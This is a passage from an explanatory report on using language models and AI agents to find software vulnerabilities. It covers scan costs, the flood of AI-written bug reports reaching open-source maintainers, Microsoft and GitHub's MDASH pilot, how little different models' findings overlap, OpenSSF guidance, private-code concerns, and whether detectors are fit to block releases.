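Detection with language models, which Li and colleagues describe as expensive, varies widely in cost. RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 used 225 million input tokens and cost $1,248 on a single project, and LLMDFA with GPT-4 once ran for more than three days. But the two agents that found the most flaws were among the cheaper systems. Codex used about two million input tokens per project, took less time on average than CodeQL, and cost $129 for all 24 projects, or less than $4 for each warning that proved real.

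At those prices, people's time is the larger expense. If checking a warning takes an hour, each real finding takes about an hour and a quarter of checking with Codex and nearly five hours with Claude Code. With the imaginary tool that has 60% recall, it would take seven hours. The price of a scan starts to matter when a team scans often. A team that ran Codex on all its code after each of 100 changes a day would pay over $500 a day, so it would have to limit the scan to the changed code or run it overnight.

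### Reports that reach the maintainers

Open-source maintainers do much of the work of reading vulnerability reports, whether or not they asked for a scan. Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the security foundation OpenSSF, estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

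GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) recounts that curl's maintainers ended their bug bounty programme after AI-written reports multiplied, each taking hours to validate. LeadDev adds that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, opposed charging reporters a deposit instead. Later reports from Anthropic's scanning service included a few confirmed vulnerabilities, but most described none and still had to be read.

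Poor reports have also become harder to recognise. Bug reports to QEMU, a program that emulates computers, rose sharply from about March 2026. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes one person who filed 120 plausible issues within minutes, and a single report of nearly 4,000 words whose point was that corrupted data makes the receiving program stop. Many of the new reports include a test case that runs, which QEMU's developers had long asked for, but someone still has to read the persuasive text around it to judge whether the issue matters.

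GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried to take over this work in a pilot named after Microsoft's MDASH system. *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026) describes MDASH as more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. The rest can't all be counted as false positives, because some were duplicates.

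A Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. A Microsoft model scanned the code first, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a repair, spending about two days on each project. That is between one and seven hours of expert time per report sent, depending on whether one researcher or all seven worked those two days.

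By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. Only 12% of Anthropic's reports had a known patch, and the suggested repairs may well explain the difference. The six projects also had the advantage of money from a GitHub security fund. ImageMagick's maintainer said that an ordinary security report took 30 minutes to an hour to understand before work on a repair could start, and that the pilot's reports were much faster to understand.

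The Security Lab runs its own audits in a similar way. Its researcher Peter Stöckli told Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, that a person validates every report before it goes out and that each report includes a demonstration of the flaw. The lab tries to handle false positives itself, and Stöckli credits this approach for a fix rate of 95%. Its agents begin by listing a program's components, entry points and intended behaviour. Knowing beforehand that a library function may be meant to run commands, for example, should prevent some of the most common false alarms that Li and colleagues found.

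But checking by hand is hard to scale. In August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 of its repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5 (Apache Software Foundation, *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 2026). At the pilot's pace of two days per project, a team of the same size would need 460 working days to check the results.

### Different models, different findings

If a team can afford only one scan, its choice of model may determine what it finds. Echo, a security vendor, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. Removing repeats, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false positives reduced 446 findings to 121. Of these, one was reported by all three models, 20 were reported by two, and 100 were reported by only one (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*).

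So little overlap suggests that many issues remain. Ecologists who count species from repeated samples estimate the total, including those nobody has seen, as at least

S + ((m − 1) / m) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number seen, m the number of samples, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. Echo's figures give about 290 issues, of which the three models together found fewer than half. This assumes that all 121 are real and that the models searched independently. False findings that got through the checks would tend to appear only once and would push the estimate up.

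Echo's test has other weak points. The company has an interest in showing that vulnerability hunting is complicated, and it didn't name the projects because disclosure was still under way. Two runs of the same model would also disagree somewhat, because the answers are unstable, and Mitchell doesn't report how much. In the study of whole projects, Codex and Claude Code found largely the same known flaws, so the low overlap may be specific to new code or to Echo's method.

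Severity ratings were also unreliable. The models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after validation. The scan cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos had the most validated findings. GLM-5.3 found some that the other two missed, but it was the worst at judging what an attacker could exploit.

### The OpenSSF's advice

The foundation's guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*, addresses several of these problems (summarised in OpenSSF, 2026). It recommends using separate steps to propose and confirm findings, because an agent that attempts both at once often dismisses real flaws. It also recommends running the model repeatedly, with more than one approach, until it stops producing anything useful. Developers are advised to start with a short prompt and a hint about where to look instead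 of an elaborate system.

This advice comes from practitioners, not an experiment, but the evidence fits most of it. However, repeated runs add false alarms. If each run wrongly flags an independent 10% of benign functions, three runs together flag 27%. More runs are therefore worthwhile only if the confirming step is cheap and accurate.

The guide warns that models' patches often treat only a symptom, break other features or introduce new flaws, so every patch needs automated tests and a human reviewer. Agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a person approving risky actions. After fixing a flaw, developers should write a test or a static analyser rule that catches it. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time.

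### Private code

Open-source projects have no code to hide, but a company that prompts a closed model has to send its code to the provider. A function-level prompt reveals one function, while an agent sends every file it opens, along with its reasoning about how to attack the program. The company therefore needs to know how long the provider keeps this material, who can read it and whether it may be used for training. The list of unrepaired flaws is often more sensitive than the code, since it would save an attacker most of the work. QEMU asks reporters to mark security bugs as confidential for this reason, and the MDASH pilot kept its reports private.

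Running a detector on the company's own machines keeps secret code from leaving the company, and small trained detectors are easy to run this way. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 need much more hardware, but Echo's results suggest that a company that gave up closed models would lose only some of the findings. A mixed system can reduce the information that leaves the company, though some still does. For example, DREA's local explorer passes on only the facts that the larger model requests. An agent with access to a company's network can also damage it, so the advice on sandboxes applies to local models too.

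### Ranking, proposing and blocking

Trained detectors are most useful for ranking code that people or agents will review anyway, because they are cheap to run and give each function a score. CodeBERT's 204 alarms under the 0.5% limit make up less than 1% of PrimeVul's test functions and contain 11% of the flaws. More than one in three of these flagged functions has a real flaw, compared with one in 37 functions picked at random. False alarms do less harm here because the reviewer already planned to read code. But it is dangerous to treat the bottom of the list as safe, because it contains most of the flaws. Developers also shouldn't use the ranking to check a repair, because these detectors often give the same result for the flawed and repaired versions.

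Agents are better suited to proposing findings for confirmation, because they can trace the input and supply a test for the person who checks the finding. A prompted model that sees one function can also propose findings, but someone else must then trace the input. Either way, the pipeline needs a separate confirmation step, and a person should read the result before it goes to a maintainer. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes MDASH in this role, with only validated findings appearing as alerts in the GitHub tools developers already use.

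Neither kind is ready to block a release by itself. Suppose a release changes 200 functions, all of them benign. Even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the errors are independent, and at 10% a false alarm is practically certain. A release that passes isn't safe either, since a detector as strict as that misses nearly nine flaws in ten. Codex has a much better record, but a rule that stopped every release with a Codex warning would have stopped 18 of the 24 current projects in the study by Li and colleagues, two of them over false warnings alone. And because a second run may give a different answer, a developer in a hurry could simply repeat the scan until it passed.

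A failing test is a better reason to stop a release. If an agent has produced an input that crashes the program, and a developer has confirmed that the crash occurs in the real software and that an attacker could cause it, the pipeline can run that input against every later version without using the language model again. For `read_name`, the test would supply a 200-byte name and check that the function reports an error.
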